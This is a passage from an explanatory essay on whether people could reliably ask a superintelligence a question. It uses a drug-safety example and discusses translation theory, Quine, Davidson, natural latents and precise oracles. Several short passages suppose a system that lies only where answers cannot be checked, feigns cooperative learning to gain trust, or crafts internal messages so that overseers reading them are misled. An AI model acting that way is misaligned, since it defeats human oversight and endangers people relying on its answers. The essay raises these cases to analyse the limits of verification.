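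It could test interpreters on questions whose answers it already knows, such as which patients in past trials developed liver damage, and then put the drug question through an interpreter that had passed every test. This is probably the best use of the method. With enough varied tests, it would reject nearly all the interpreters that produce nonsense, but it could not reject one that is right about everything tested and wrong about the drug. Juba and Sudan give the example of two parties who have swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise". Unless something ties these words to the world, the conversation makes perfect sense to both parties. Juba and Sudan therefore don't claim that a successful questioner has learned the helper's language. A further problem is that the system's concepts may not match ours at all.

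These tests also would not expose a helper that answered truthfully whenever the ministry could check and lied about the drug. In the Hex case, the questioner checks the answer it will use, whereas the ministry would be checking other answers and hoping that the one about the drug is equally good.

The search could also do harm. Goldreich and colleagues argue that acting on a false hypothesis does only limited damage before the questioner notices and drops it. With a printer, the damage is some wasted paper, but a system that runs laboratories could do much more harm if it mistook a garbled message for an order. Goldreich and colleagues offer their method as a proof that communication is possible and say they do not recommend implementing it. A later survey, *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), found that work on the theory still dealt with simple logical languages and the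 printer example.

### Teaching a language from arithmetic upwards

The search leaves all the work to the questioner, who is far less capable than the system. Teaching would shift most of that work to the system. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language for this purpose in *Lincos* (1960). He meant it for radio messages to extraterrestrials, whose replies might take years, so the messages had to teach the language without any conversation.

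A Lincos transmission begins with pulses. Three pulses stand for the number three, and a pulse of a certain length illustrates that length of time. A new signal then appears between two equal groups of pulses, again and again with different numbers:

· · · = · · ·

· · · · · = · · · · ·

After many examples, the recipient should infer that the new signal means "equals". Signals for "greater than", "less than" and "plus" can be taught in the same way. Each new term builds on earlier ones. Freudenthal thought he could eventually describe physics and even simple stories to any sufficiently humanlike recipient.

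Juba and Sudan object that he never defined "humanlike" and so could not prove that the method works. The method relies on the intended concept becoming obvious to the recipient after enough examples, and nobody knows how many are enough. The lines above would also be true if the signal meant "is no greater than", or if it meant that the two numbers are both odd or both even. Adding more true statements about equal numbers would not rule out either reading.

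The ministry has an advantage over Freudenthal because its recipient can answer within seconds. It can send five pulses and the signal, then wait for the system to complete the line. A reply of seven pulses would show that the system had picked up the wrong rule, and the ministry could correct it at once. Juba and Sudan suggest a stronger test that uses computer programs. The questioner sends a program that is easy to run but infeasible to run backwards, and asks the system to run it on a random input, send the output, and then reveal the input. If the program turns that input into that output, the system must have understood at least the instruction to run the program, since it could hardly have produced such a pair by accident.

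A superintelligence would presumably learn arithmetic this way very quickly, and mistakes would be easy to spot because both sides can do the sums. They would be harder to spot as the lessons moved towards the words the ministry needs. The system could describe the drug as an arrangement of atoms and a dose as a number of molecules, but no calculation would show whether it had understood "safe". Juba and Sudan point out that Lincos requires every concept to be definable by a list of examples. The ministry could list drugs that it considers safe and unsafe, but the system could learn a rule that fits the whole list and still classifies the next drug differently from the ministry.

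An unwilling system might not respond to the lessons, or it might pretend to learn slowly. A deceptive one could be an excellent pupil, since succeeding at arithmetic would do it no harm and would earn the ministry's trust.

### Translating from text alone

Both methods so far need the system to reply. If it consists of several parts or copies, the ministry could perhaps record the messages they send one another instead. The ministry would then have a large amount of untranslated text, much as biologists have recordings of sperm whales.

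Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when someone could translate such a collection. Their method picks, from a set of possible translators, the one whose English output is most plausible overall. A language model can estimate plausibility. GPT-3, for example, assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

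They illustrate this with three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. Suppose a reader knows no Welsh but knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark". *Eog* must then be "salmon", which leaves *bennog* as "herring". The reader can translate all three sentences without a dictionary because the pattern of who eats whom fits them in only one way.

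The general theory makes several assumptions:

- A correct translator exists and is among the candidates. To define "correct", Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid fluent in both whale and English.
- Different messages have different translations. (They also sketch a version without this assumption.)
- The measure of plausibility never treats a correct translation as impossible.

They do not assume that the two languages have similar grammar or deal with the same subjects. How well the method works depends on how much common ground there is, and they analyse this in two simplified models. One generalises the Welsh example. Each language describes which things in a network are related to which others, and a translator matches the things one by one. With at least 99 per cent probability, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

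log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things English can name, r is the number the unknown language can name, and m is the number of recorded messages. d is the average number of relations per thing, and α is how closely the two languages agree about those relations, from 0 to 1. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first. The first term is the error from things whose relations look so alike that we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of text. A richer language (larger d) has fewer such things. Halving α quadruples the first term.

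The other model assumes nothing about grammar. It relies on nonsense that both languages avoid, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", because a wrong translator will sooner or later produce some. In this case the error is at most of the order of

L / (β × min(m, T)),

where L is the length of the translator in bits, β is the share of texts that count as nonsense in both languages, and T is the number of different texts in the unknown language. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that in some cases no method can do much better.

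Suppose a tenth of all texts are nonsense in both languages and the translator takes 1,000 bits to describe. On the exact version of the bound, about 840,000 recorded messages would be enough to make the ministry 99 per cent sure of mistranslating no more than one in twenty, if the language had over 13 million different texts. The number of messages needed grows only in proportion to the length of the translator's description, while the number of candidate translators doubles with every bit. The bound doesn't cover computing time, so even though the messages may contain enough information to identify the right translator, finding it still means searching through 10³⁰¹ candidates.

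Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models only on artificial data, in one case by matching nine things to ten. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) tested translation without paired examples on languages that AI agents had invented. One agent saw a photograph and sent six symbols, and another had to pick that photograph from ten. After training, the second agent was right 71 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were. The researchers then trained a translation program on the agents' messages and, separately, on English captions.

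They scored the translations on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much the wording overlaps with captions written by people. The scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. These are poor translations, but the same method scored only 5.7 on Chinese captions, of which there were fewer. The program typically got the main subject right and some details wrong. In one case it added a mouse that wasn't in the picture, and a reader who saw only the English could not have known.

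The agents also had far more in common with English speakers than an alien mind might. They processed images with a network trained on photographs that people had labelled, and the English text described the same collection of pictures. Even so, each training run seemed to produce a different language, so the ministry might have to start again whenever someone retrained the system. Richer languages were not reliably easier to translate either. The agents used the most varied messages when they had to distinguish, say, a giraffe from a cow, and those messages got the lowest translation scores. This gives the theory's most hopeful prediction little support, though it doesn't refute the theory, which measures complexity differently.

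Without the pictures, it is hard to tell whether a translation is good. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), an earlier study of agents' messages, tested whether a translation let the listener infer the speaker's beliefs and whether it let the two work together. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that uses only the English output. A conversation is translated one piece at a time, and the test measures how often the pieces make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents fluent sentences will fail because it translates each piece without access to the neighbouring ones, so it can't make its inventions fit together. In trials on constructed languages and on human languages with little available text, the scores agreed closely with those from standard tests that use correct translations.

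Nobody has yet done this for whales. Paradise, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WhAM*, present a model of sperm whale sounds as a step towards translation. Project CETI, the organisation behind much of this research, hopes to play such sounds to whales and see how they react, according to Atmos' *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*

The shuffling test would miss a translator that made the same mistake every time. If it always swapped "left" and "right", every conversation would still run smoothly. Many consistent mistakes eventually produce translations that contradict known facts. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a translator that always turns "reef" into "ocean basin" ends up placing sea turtles where there are none. But they acknowledge that two parties could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

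As far as anyone knows, whales are not trying to mislead the people recording them. But a superintelligence that knew the ministry was reading its internal messages could write them so that the most plausible English translation was coherent and consistent with everything the ministry knew, but gave false information about the drug.

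## Whether the same words would refer to the same things

Even if the system speaks good English and has no wish to deceive anyone, it may not mean by "safe" what the ministry means. A long and sensible conversation is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems, because two speakers can agree on every sentence they have exchanged and still disagree about the next one.

Philosophers studied this problem before people could talk to machines. They asked how a linguist could translate the language of a people no outsider had met.

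### The rabbit problem

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine published the best-known case in 1960. A linguist is trying to learn a language without an interpreter or a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. Once she has worked out which of his words means yes, she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many different situations. He agrees when there is a rabbit about and disagrees when there isn't.

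She now has good evidence that "Gavagai", as a whole sentence, works like "there's a rabbit", but much less evidence that the word refers to rabbits. It might refer to brief stages of a rabbit's life or to attached rabbit parts, since both are present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its current stage. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, and a "yes" would seem to rule out stages. But the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is a stage of the same animal as", in which case a speaker who meant stages would also say "yes".

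Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say, or would say if asked, and still contradict each other. He also held that there is no fact about which manual is right. Philosophers dispute this. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) cites proposed counterexamples by Evans and Fodor, along with attempts to patch Quine's argument.

Quine thought that examining the speaker's brain would not settle the matter either. He granted that a bilingual person has some way of matching the two languages somewhere in their nerves. But another bilingual could speak each language exactly the same way and match them differently. The same might be true of two AI systems that gave identical answers to every question.

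Much of this would do the ministry no harm. A drug that poisons patients also poisons stages of patients, so banning it protects both. The ministry needs to worry about differences in meaning that would eventually affect someone's health. Quine's argument suggests where to expect them. The more directly observation governs a sentence, as with "This patient's skin is yellow", the less room there is for rival translations. Quine's example of a sentence that leaves a great deal of room is "Neutrinos lack mass". "The drug will be safe for twenty years" has many observable consequences, but the ministry can't observe them yet.

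### Whether a mind could be wholly untranslatable

If translation is as loose as that, a superintelligence might have concepts so foreign that none of its sentences corresponded to any of ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People describe a set of concepts as something that organises the world or fits the evidence. But to organise a closet, you need to be able to tell the things in it apart, so anyone who organises the same things as we do already shares many of our concepts. And to fit all the evidence there could ever be is simply to be true.
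2. A wholly foreign set of concepts would therefore have to be a language that was mostly true but that nobody could translate into ours.
3. We have no grasp of what "true" means for a language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to produce, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the first.
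4. So nobody can make sense of a language that is mostly true and entirely untranslatable.

Davidson did allow for local failures of translation. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. To interpret anyone, you have to work out what they believe and what they mean at the same time, and you can only begin by assuming that they are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson held that no evidence can force you to say that a difference lies in the other person's concepts rather than in their beliefs.

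This is partly good news for the ministry. If it can hold a conversation with the system at all, the two must agree about a great deal, and they can use what they share to describe what they don't. However, the argument only limits what people could recognise as a language. A system could still reason with categories that never appeared in anything it told us.

Charity is also risky when the speaker knows far more than the listener. Suppose the ministry approved a drug years ago and the system now calls it unsafe. The officials could conclude that the system has discovered something, or that it uses "unsafe" oddly, like the man with the yawl. If they apply charity, they will prefer the reading on which the system agrees with the ministry, so they might dismiss a true warning as an odd use of the word. They would do better to treat disagreement as likely wherever the system has better evidence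 than they do, since Davidson allows for differences of opinion that can be explained in this way.

### A mismatch that familiar cases don't reveal

An ontology mismatch occurs when a term in the question corresponds to nothing, or to several things, in the system's model of the world. Suppose the ministry calls a drug safe if nobody comes to harm from it. The system's model might have no category that matches this definition exactly, but two that come close. Category A contains drugs that cause no bodily damage to the people who take them or to their children. Category B contains drugs that neither the people who take them nor their descendants ever object to.

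| Drug | The ministry's "safe" | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mild painkiller at the usual dose | yes | yes | yes |
| A drug that destroys the liver | no | no | no |
| A drug that causes birth defects | no | no | no |
| A new drug that harms only the takers' grandchildren | no | yes | no |
| A new drug that slowly weakens the heart and leaves takers unable to mind | no | no | yes |

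The ministry can test the system on every drug in its archive. If all of them are like the drugs in the top three rows, the answers will be correct whichever of the three meanings the system has given the word. Suppose the officials start out thinking the three meanings equally likely. Each meaning predicts the same answer to every test question, so the probabilities stay at one third each however many tests the officials run. Training has the same weakness, because a system that used any of the three meanings would earn the same reward on familiar drugs.

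The tests are still worth running because they rule out every category that gives wrong answers about ordinary drugs, such as one that covers only deaths.

The system in this story need not be dishonest. It could sincerely report that the drug falls in category A, using the only word the ministry gave it, and see no reason to mention grandchildren. Friedl and colleagues assume that such cases don't arise.

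### When the system changes its model of the world

A system could also start with human categories and later replace them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear at all. Its goal no longer has a definite meaning, which De Blanc calls an ontological crisis. A question about temperature asked in the old terms would have the same problem.

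He proposes looking for the translations between the old model and the new one that come closest to preserving their structure. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. A program searches for the pair of translations that minimizes the total discrepancy.

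De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the corresponding end of the old one, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. The program matched the new middle position about equally with the second and third old positions.

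| Position in the new corridor | Matching position in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

"Are you at the right-hand end?" therefore remains a good question after the discovery, but "Are you in the second position?" does not. The translation from old to new splits the old second position between the new second position, with a weight of about 72 per cent, and the new third position, with a weight of 27 per cent. An agent in the middle of the corridor therefore has no straightforward answer to the second question.

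The example is tiny, and de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also starts from a model that somebody wrote by hand. Nobody has written down the ministry's concept of safety in that form, and a modern AI system learns its model of the world and stores it as billions of unlabeled numbers. To use anything like de Blanc's method, the ministry would first have to identify the system's categories.

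Researchers have had some success identifying the categories that older language models use. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined BERT and ELMo by training a program on a yes-or-no task that it had to answer using categories nobody had specified. The categories that emerged included familiar ones, such as whether a name belongs to a person, and some beyond the standard ones, such as a distinction between large and small numbers. But researchers judge that a category is familiar from the examples they have examined, so the resemblance can't show how the model would classify a case unlike any of them.

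### Why different minds might share concepts

The table shows that a mismatch over "safe" could happen without anyone noticing, but nothing so far suggests that one is likely. If different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, the ministry would have less to worry about.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave one reason to expect this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). Every intelligence has limited time, space and materials, so it needs efficient ways of thinking, and for some purposes very few exist. Minsky once examined thousands of the simplest possible computing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting. He inferred that aliens would have arithmetic, because anyone searching among simple ideas will come across it early and find no close alternatives. The argument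 is strong for counting but weaker for "safe", a complicated idea with many close alternatives, including the two in the table.

The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader version, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world itself contains certain summaries that are useful for predicting one part of it from another, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use them. Temperature is an example. A litre of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but their temperature is almost the only thing about them that helps to predict what a distant thermometer will show.

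Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each explain two observations, X₁ and X₂, by means of some unobserved quantity. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the same gas. Alice uses the quantity Λ and Bob uses some other quantity, which may be nothing like hers. The theorem requires two things of both:

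- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each one's unobserved quantity accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once Bob knows the value of his quantity, learning X₁ gives him no further help in predicting X₂. The same goes for Alice.

Alice then wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's quantity could work out the value of hers, whatever quantity Bob happens to use. The theorem gives her this guarantee if her quantity also satisfies a third condition, and only then:

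- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a quantity that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature approximately qualifies, because one can measure it in either portion of the gas and the portions share nothing else that matters.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's quantity accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's Λ, since X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so Bob's quantity must contain enough information to determine Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his quantity, which trivially accounts for what X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's guarantee covers that choice too, so X₁ must determine Λ. By the same reasoning, so must X₂.

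The result still holds approximately when there are small errors, which matters because real cases are never exact. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. She starts with no idea of the bias. Her two notes nearly always match. Someone who has seen all the flips in one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note on the other, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her note on average.

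This is encouraging for common side effects. Suppose the drug gives headaches to a tenth of the people in a trial. If the ministry splits 30,000 participants into two halves, both will show nearly the same rate, and once that rate is known, data from one half will barely help predict the other. Any mind that makes the same predictions about the trial as the ministry, and fully explains the connection between the halves, must have the headache rate somewhere in its model.

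But the redundancy condition fails for a fatal reaction that strikes one person in 100,000. Each half of the trial has an 86 per cent chance of containing no case, so neither half determines the rate. The agreement condition is an even greater obstacle. The theorem doesn't apply where the two sides predict different things, and the ministry wants to ask a superintelligence about year fifteen because it expects the system to make better predictions than its own officials. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

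They also offer evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already sort the world much as adults do. Researchers have found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks. Huh and colleagues' 2024 work on what they named the Platonic representation hypothesis suggests that different modern networks largely come to represent things in common ways.

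A striking result of this kind came a year later. Many AI models turn text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each model does this in its own way, so one model's numbers can't be compared directly with another's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between two models' embeddings without ever showing it both models' embeddings of the same text. In the best cases, the translated embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct one, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The program could do this only because the two models had arranged meanings in similar patterns.

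These results make it less likely that a system trained on human text would have no concept close to "safe". They are much weaker evidence that it would draw the boundary in the same place. Categories A and B would both be very close to the ministry's concept when averaged over ordinary texts, because those texts are mostly about ordinary drugs. The networks also learned from much the same human writing and photographs, so their agreement may come from that shared material as much as from the world. A system that had learned physics and biology from its own instruments would be a better test.

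### Why their concepts might differ

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky predicts that a powerful AI will not think in the concepts people use. One of his reasons is that words record only the surface of human thinking. A system that learns to produce the same words has to find its own method of producing them, and nothing in the training requires that method to resemble human thinking.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, share the expectation and treat it as a premise. They cite a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo astonished expert players with its 37th move and went on to beat the champion Lee Sedol. They suggest that AlphaGo recognised a pattern on the board for which people had no concept, and they believe people still don't understand it.

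They argue against the view that larger models will end up with human concepts. They say the gap between human and machine concepts appeared to close while machines were catching up with people. It should widen again once machines are better than people at something, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what the machine does. They also expect some oddities to remain inexplicable to humans, such as a meaningless word in a prompt that drastically changes the response.

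The oddities show that current models sometimes process language very differently from people, although better training may remove some of them. The argument from superior ability is incomplete because a system can gain a new concept without losing the old ones. A doctor who learns about receptors, for example, can still use the word "headache" exactly as her patients do. New concepts would make a full answer harder for people to understand, but they needn't prevent the system from understanding the question.

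The same point applies to Yudkowsky's prediction. Even if a superintelligence thought in entirely foreign concepts, it could presumably work out ours, much as a historian of medicine can learn what a medieval physician would have counted as an excess of black bile. The ministry would then have to get the system to answer using the officials' concept rather than the nearest one of its own. Ordinary training on familiar drugs doesn't reward it for making that distinction.

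### Whether words keep the meaning people gave them

Some philosophers think this way of posing the problem puts too much weight on what is inside the system. Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends largely on its history and on the community that uses it. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when he says "elm", because he got the word from people who can tell the difference and means to use it as they do.

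Cappelen and Dever applied this approach to machines in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), arguing that facts outside an AI system could help determine what its outputs are about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) conclude that there is good reason to think a language model's words can refer to things as ours do. A model may never have seen an elm, but the word "elm" in its training text has a history that leads back to real elms through the people who wrote about them. A critic could reply that the man intends to use "elm" as others use it, and that a model may have no such intention.

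If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "safe" could mean the same in the system's answers as in the ministry's question, whatever categories the system used internally. But this would help little in practice. The man who refers to elms may still call a beech an elm. A system that sorted drugs by category A and called the results "safe" would be making a false statement about safety instead of a true one about category A, but the grandchildren would fall ill either way. Externalism is also less reassuring about a system that invented its own language, since its words would have no history of human use.

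### Repairing the mismatch

The obvious remedy is to define "safe" by examples. The table suggests using drugs that are safe under some possible meanings and unsafe under others, such as an imaginary drug that harms only the grandchildren of people who take it. Another ordinary drug would not narrow down the meaning. If each example eliminates half of the remaining meanings, twenty examples are enough to reduce a million to one.

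The ministry has to think of the strange cases itself and then decide what it would say about them, which is difficult. Officials might disagree about whether a drug is safe if it makes people content but takes away all their ambition, or discover that they had never decided. In that case, their word "safe" has no settled meaning for the system to match. The system could help by proposing cases that its nearest categories classify differently, but only if it was willing to help and recognised that there was a difference worth raising.

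The ministry could also ask the question in several vocabularies. It could ask how many people who take the drug will die, how many of their descendants will have a serious illness, what changes the drug will make to human cells, and what a family would notice at home. These questions depend less on the word "safe", and several are close to observation, where Quine saw the least room for rival translations. If the system says that the drug is safe and also that many grandchildren will have heart defects, the ministry has found the mismatch. If all the answers fit together, there could still be a mismatch, because the ministry's vocabularies may all leave out the thing that goes wrong.

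A system trained on human text is at particular risk of taking "safe" to mean "people would call it safe". The two meanings agree for nearly every drug in the archive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to separate them in the training data. Most text would enter the data as a claim somebody made, with its source and date. The form used for plain facts would apply only to things like direct measurements, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The ministry could then ask about the hypothesis "the drug harms nobody" without asking what people would say about it. The paper sets out what this sorting must achieve but offers no finished method for doing it. It also acknowledges that wording alone doesn't fix what a hypothesis means, and relies on the wider pattern of evidence to do so.

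The most ambitious repair is to coin new words. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should do this both to name machine concepts and to teach human concepts to machines. They grant that a long enough description in existing words might do just as well, but a short word like "house" is easier to use than a description of a house, and it combines with other words, as in "houseboat". Labelling something inside a model with a familiar word also encourages people to assume that they understand it. Researchers at OpenAI once found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's version of sentiment its own label, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

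They make such words by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it until the model responds to it as intended. They created words for human notions of response length and variety, and another for what the model itself treats as a good response. A ministry could try to do the same with two words, one for its own concept of safety and one for whichever of the system's categories comes closest to it.

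It could then ask the system what the words mean. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tested this with questionnaires that asked models what kind of answer a coined word called for. One word, starting from the numbers for the ordinary word "single", was trained to make the model give incorrect answers, and the model's description of it specifically mentioned incorrect answers. Some questions produced no useful description for some words, so the researchers had another model, Gemini, summarise the replies to the whole questionnaire.

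This is an impressive result for a word whose meaning the researchers already knew. If a word named one of a superintelligence's own categories, the ministry would have no known meaning to check the description against. The description would also be in ordinary words, and "causes no lasting harm" could be as ambiguous as "safe". If the ministry coined a word and taught it to the system using only familiar drugs, the word would be no better than "safe" at distinguishing the three columns of the table, though officials might be less likely to assume they knew what it meant.

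## Choosing and phrasing the question

Even if the ministry and the system mean the same thing by every word they use, the ministry still has to decide what to ask. "Is the drug safe?" doesn't specify the dose, the patients or the period, so the system would have to guess them. How easily the ministry can ask a more precise question depends on what kind of answer it wants.

### Five kinds of question

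| The answer is | Example | What the ministry must specify | How it could recognise a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal fact | Can this dosing formula ever give a child more than 5 mg per kilogram? | The formula and the range of ages and weights | Check a proof or a counterexample |
| A prediction | How many takers will have a heart attack within ten years? | The takers, the dates and what counts as a heart attack | Wait ten years and count |
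| A cause | Did the drug cause the heart attacks in the trial? | What the patients would have taken instead | Compare them with a randomly chosen group that took something else |
| A design | What change to the drug would spare the liver? | Every property the new version must have | Test for those properties, and hope the list was complete |
| A value judgement | Should the ministry license the drug? | Whose interests count, and how much | No measurement settles it |

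A ten-year prediction can take ten years to check. In the meantime, the ministry could ask for hundreds of forecasts that come due within a month and see whether events the system rates 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A good record would be some evidence that the longer forecast is reliable, though whatever causes harm in year ten may have no effect in the first month.

Questions about causes have a different problem. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes heart attacks in general, but nobody can observe whether a particular patient would have had her heart attack without the drug.

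Most practical questions are of more than one kind. Whether to license the drug depends on predictions about deaths and on how many deaths the ministry would accept in return for the benefits. The ministry can ask the system for the predictions and weigh the deaths against the benefits itself, although its choice of which predictions to ask for already reflects its values.

### A machine that solves only precise problems

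In *Asking Precise Questions*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a box that is as smart as a million Einsteins cooperating for a century on every question, but that can solve only precisely stated problems. The user writes a program that scores any proposed answer, and the box looks for an answer that scores as high as possible.

The user can't ask for a program that plays Go well, but they can ask for one that beats a particular Go program, even with a nine-stone handicap. The box might then return a program that exploits one quirk of that opponent and loses to everyone else.

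The user can't say "analyse the result of this experiment" either. Christiano's substitutes are to ask for the values of ten parameters that best explain the data, or for a short program that predicts the data. Before the ministry could do this with its drug trial, it would have to settle several things:

- Which results need explaining. Deaths, liver tests and patients' own reports may point in different directions.
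- Which explanations are allowed. Somebody has to choose the model that has the ten parameters.
- How much accuracy is worth an extra line of program. If length costs nothing, a program that simply prints out the trial records gets a perfect score.
- What to assume about the patients who dropped out.

A good statistician makes these choices by considering why the ministry ran the trial, but the scoring program doesn't include that purpose. The ministry also wants the trial records only as evidence about a billion people who were not in the trial.

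Today's language models accept vague requests, but small differences in wording can then determine what the user left open. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models received the same data on gene activity with two instructions that meant nearly the same thing. The models picked noticeably different genes, even where repeating each instruction gave very stable results. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been right to treat them differently. But someone who used only one of them would have seen stable results and had no hint that the choice of genes depended on the wording.

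Christiano doubted that a single question to the box could solve any real problem. Unlimited questions would be more useful, because early answers could help people state later questions precisely. The ministry might ask for a program that correctly predicts the shapes of known proteins, then use it to state a precise question about which proteins the drug will bind to. A reader of the post recalled a science-fiction story in which an oracle helps no one, because a person who knows exactly what to ask already has most of the answer. This objection is fair for the first question but weaker for later ones, which can draw on earlier answers.

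### Asking only for proofs

The most restricted version of the box would answer only whether a formal statement is provable. Yudkowsky arrives at this design in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* through an imaginary conversation between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice eventually proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and the AI try to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. A simple program would check the proof and output 1 or 0, and then thermite would destroy the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

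The case for its safety is strong. Nobody reads anything the AI has written, so it has very little opportunity to persuade or deceive. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so people can trust a 1 regardless of what the AI wants. A 0 is less informative, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or chosen to withhold one.

Bob, speaking as a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, then objects that the system is useless. He says such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but his own just a week or a month ahead, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". If Alice let the AI suggest theorems, it would be more useful, but it could also influence what people build.

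A proof that an insulin pump's software can never deliver more than a set dose would be useful. But the ministry can't state its main question as something to prove, because the answer depends on facts about human bodies. At most, it could get a proof of what a mathematical model of the liver predicts at a certain dose.

Even in mathematics, people often write down a different question from the one they meant to ask. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website now collects. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on the 700 that the site still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how human mathematicians graded 200 of the solutions:

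| Grade | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Nearly four in five of the correct solutions answered the wrong question, usually because a technical term had more than one accepted definition. The website explained which one it used, but nobody had told the agent, so a better briefing would have prevented many of these errors. In other cases, someone had copied the problem wrongly, or Erdős himself had misstated it. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification doesn't help here, because it checks the proof against the written statement, not the intended problem.

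The same thing happened when a team compiled *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems. They considered Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, but dropped it because the version they had found follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute.

Asking again can fix such mistakes if somebody notices them. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI first solved a version of the problem that may not have been intended. Contributors to an online forum worked out the intended version, and a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version. The problem now counts as solved. The ministry would have no forum of experts who already knew what a good answer about the drug would look like.

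### Asking what people would decide

Value judgements look even harder to state formally, but Christiano (2012) tried in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He called his first attempt inadequate for controlling AI, though he still thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

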